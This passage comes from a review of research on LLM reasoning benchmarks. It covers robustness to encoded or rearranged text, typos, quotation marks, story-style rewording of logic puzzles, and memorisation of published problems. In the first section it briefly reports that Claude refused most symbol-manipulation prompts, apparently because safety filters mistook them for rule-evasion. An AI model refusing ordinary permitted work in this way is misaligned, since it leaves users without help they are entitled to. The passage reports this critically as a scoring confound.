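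*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* reports these average falls in accuracy for five of its eight models.

| Model | Average fall |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 53% |

The largest average fall for any open-weight model was 54%. These percentages seem to be relative to each model's accuracy on the unedited problems, because the benchmark also reports falls of up to 100% on single edits, and a fall of 100 percentage points would require a perfect starting score. Claude's result has a different cause from the others, because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, possibly because its safety filters mistook them for attempts to get round its rules. A refusal scores zero, like a wrong answer, but doesn't show whether Claude could solve the problem.

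The main question about the open-weight models is whether they misread the problem or reasoned badly about it. Qwen3 scored 16% on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid and about 1% when it ran up and down the columns. The mathematics was identical, so the difference must come from reading the grid. Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens on problems laid out around the edge of a rectangle and solved none of them. The limit was 32,000 tokens, so it may often have reached the limit before it began the mathematics.

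To remove decoding, the researchers gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open-weight models did worse on that problem than when they were given it alone. In the models whose attention the researchers could measure, 10% to 16.5% of it went to the earlier problems while the model worked on the last one. This suggests that long earlier reasoning can interfere with later reasoning, though some responses also reached the token limit before they finished.

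That experiment shows that models can fail without misreading anything, but it doesn't measure how much of the 54% comes from misreading. Researchers could test this directly by asking the model to write out the decoded problem before solving it. Since they have the original text, a program could check the model's copy against it and calculate accuracy only for problems the model decoded correctly.

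### Typos, quotation marks and the quality of traces

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses edits that are closer to what users type, including misspellings, missing small words, stray spaces and paraphrases. In the October 2026 version (the first appeared in March), the largest average fall across six multiple-choice benchmarks is about 21 points without solved examples in the prompt and about 27 points with them. Paraphrasing did little harm to most models, but every model, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, lost at least 6 points in its worst case from typos and spacing errors. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its 9.3-point fall may overstate how fragile it is in normal use.

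The two largest falls both came from adding five quotation marks at each end of the text. This edit cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9% without solved examples, and from 33.1% to 10.7% with them. Most of these questions have four or five options, so random guessing would score well above 10.7%. Many responses probably contained no answer that the grading program could read, since it accepted only a letter inside a special tag.

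In a programming test, edits that split or misspelled words reduced Qwen-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied the broken words into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the programs wouldn't run even when the logic was right. On GSM8K, Qwen-32B scored only 65% and Llama 3.3 70B only 54% before any edit. Gemma 2 27B, an older and smaller model, scored 88% on very similar questions in GSM-Symbolic, so grading or formatting problems may have lowered these unedited scores too.

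Romanou and colleagues also estimate that presentation accounts for up to half of the variance in whether a model's answers are correct. They ran each prompt once, so this share includes chance variation between runs, and they rightly call it an upper bound. They found that a single edit changes the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases, but this figure includes every swap, even between models whose scores differ by a fraction of a point.

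GPT-5 checked whether the edits preserved meaning in 2,400 questions and flagged only five (0.2%) as missing crucial information. This is much more reassuring than the audit of GSM-NoOp-style distractors, but GPT-5 agreed with human experts on only 94% of the pairs they both examined. If most of the disagreements were over damaged questions that only the experts noticed, the true share of damaged questions would be closer to 6% than 0.2%, which is enough to explain a drop in score of several points.

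They then tested whether reasoning protects a model from such edits, using Claude Opus 4.5 with and without written reasoning. The edits lowered accuracy by 2.38 points with reasoning and 2.79 without. Their analysis finds the difference statistically significant but doesn't account for the same question appearing in several versions, which weakens the evidence. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, that reasoning amplifies the damage. In its thinking mode, GPT-5.4 lost an average of 14.7 points to random typing errors, the largest fall of any frontier system tested. With 100 questions per task, the fall measured on any one task has a standard error of several points. It is still unclear whether reasoning helps with typos. GPT-5.4's much better result on the *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* doesn't resolve this, because a model can reverse those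 edits exactly, whereas a random typo may destroy information.

Romanou and colleagues also had GPT-5 rate the quality of the traces from 0 to 100. The average was about 89 for clean questions and about 2 points lower for edited ones, and traces that led to correct answers scored higher. They infer that reasoning protects a model only when the edit hasn't damaged the reasoning. However, GPT-5's prompt included the correct answer, so it may have marked traces down simply for reaching a wrong answer, even though it was told to ignore whether the model was right. Its ratings for logic, completeness, clarity and justification were also almost perfectly correlated, which suggests that they all reflect one overall impression. Repeating the ratings without the correct answer in the prompt would show how much of the link between quality and accuracy remains.

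### Logic puzzles with known difficulty

In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, a study for the 2026 ICML conference, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues controlled both the presentation and the underlying difficulty of logic puzzles. Each puzzle is a list of statements such as "either Ann is on the Blue team or Ben is on the Red team". The model must decide whether all the statements can be true together and, if so, give an assignment that makes them true. A simple program can solve these puzzles quickly and check any assignment. The researchers usually wrote ten puzzles for each setting and put each into six wordings. In their significance tests, they counted the six versions of a puzzle as one result, so a setting with ten puzzles gave ten results rather than sixty.

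These are the results for three models on puzzles with about 50 statements, using one family of contradictory puzzles and the hardest family of consistent ones.

| Model | Contradictory: right verdict | Consistent: right verdict | Consistent: valid assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.7% | 93.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 81.7% | 98.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.7% | 100.0% | 8.3% |

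Llama's 93.3% is almost worthless, because the model calls nearly every puzzle consistent. GPT-OSS scored perfectly on the consistent puzzles but could seldom find an assignment that worked. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) avoids the first problem by pairing each consistent puzzle with an almost identical contradictory one and giving credit only when a model judges both correctly, so a model that always gives the same verdict scores zero. Scoring missing-premise questions together with their originals would similarly give no credit to a model that always answers or always abstains.

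In the study by Es-sebbani and colleagues, the six fixed wordings made little difference, but accuracy fell by about 25 points when a language model turned each statement into a short paragraph of a detective, spy or heist story. An automatic check could usually recover each statement from its paragraph, so the information was still there. Even rare reading errors would be enough to cause such a fall, because a model that reads each paragraph correctly 99% of the time will read all 50 correctly only 61% of the time.

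Changing the order of the statements also had a significant effect in every family of puzzles. In one family, shuffling improved performance, perhaps because adjacent related statements had led models to settle too early on a wrong pattern. Adding irrelevant statements to an otherwise unchanged puzzle generally hurt performance. But at the same total length, a smaller puzzle with irrelevant statements could be easier than a larger one without them. The number of irrelevant statements is therefore a poor measure of difficulty unless the total length and the size of the underlying puzzle are also known.

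### Remembering the published problem

DeepSeek-R1 may have assumed the deleted 25% discount on Kyle's book because it had memorized the published problem. It could also have reached 25% without having seen the problem, because 25% is a common discount and turns the sale price of $19.50 into a round original price of $26. A discount of 20% would give $24.38, and 30% would give $27.86.

Researchers can separate these explanations by changing a number that is still in the question. If Kyle pays $20 instead, a model that has memorized the answer may still give $26. One that has memorized the discount will answer $26.67, and one that favors round numbers may choose 20% and answer $25. An answer of $26.67 could also come from a general preference for 25%, so researchers should also write a similar new question about a jacket and ask it many times. If the model assumes 25% far more often for the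 book than for the jacket, memorization is the likely reason.

When a test replaces the numbers in a question, the new numbers should be about as easy to work with as the old ones. Larger numbers, like those in GSM-Symbolic, can lower accuracy even if the model never relied on memory. To measure how hard the numbers are to work with, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question, which gives a rough count of the digits a solver has to handle.

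Memorisation can also make a distractor look more harmful than it is. A model that can solve 80 of 100 published problems and has memorised the answers to 15 of the rest would score 95% on the clean questions. If an added sentence changes the problems just enough that the model can't reproduce the memorised answers, its score falls to 80%. The 15-point drop looks like harm from the distractor, even though the model can still solve the same 80 problems. Giving both versions the same new numbers makes the memorised answers wrong for the clean questions too, so the model would score 80% with or without the distractor.
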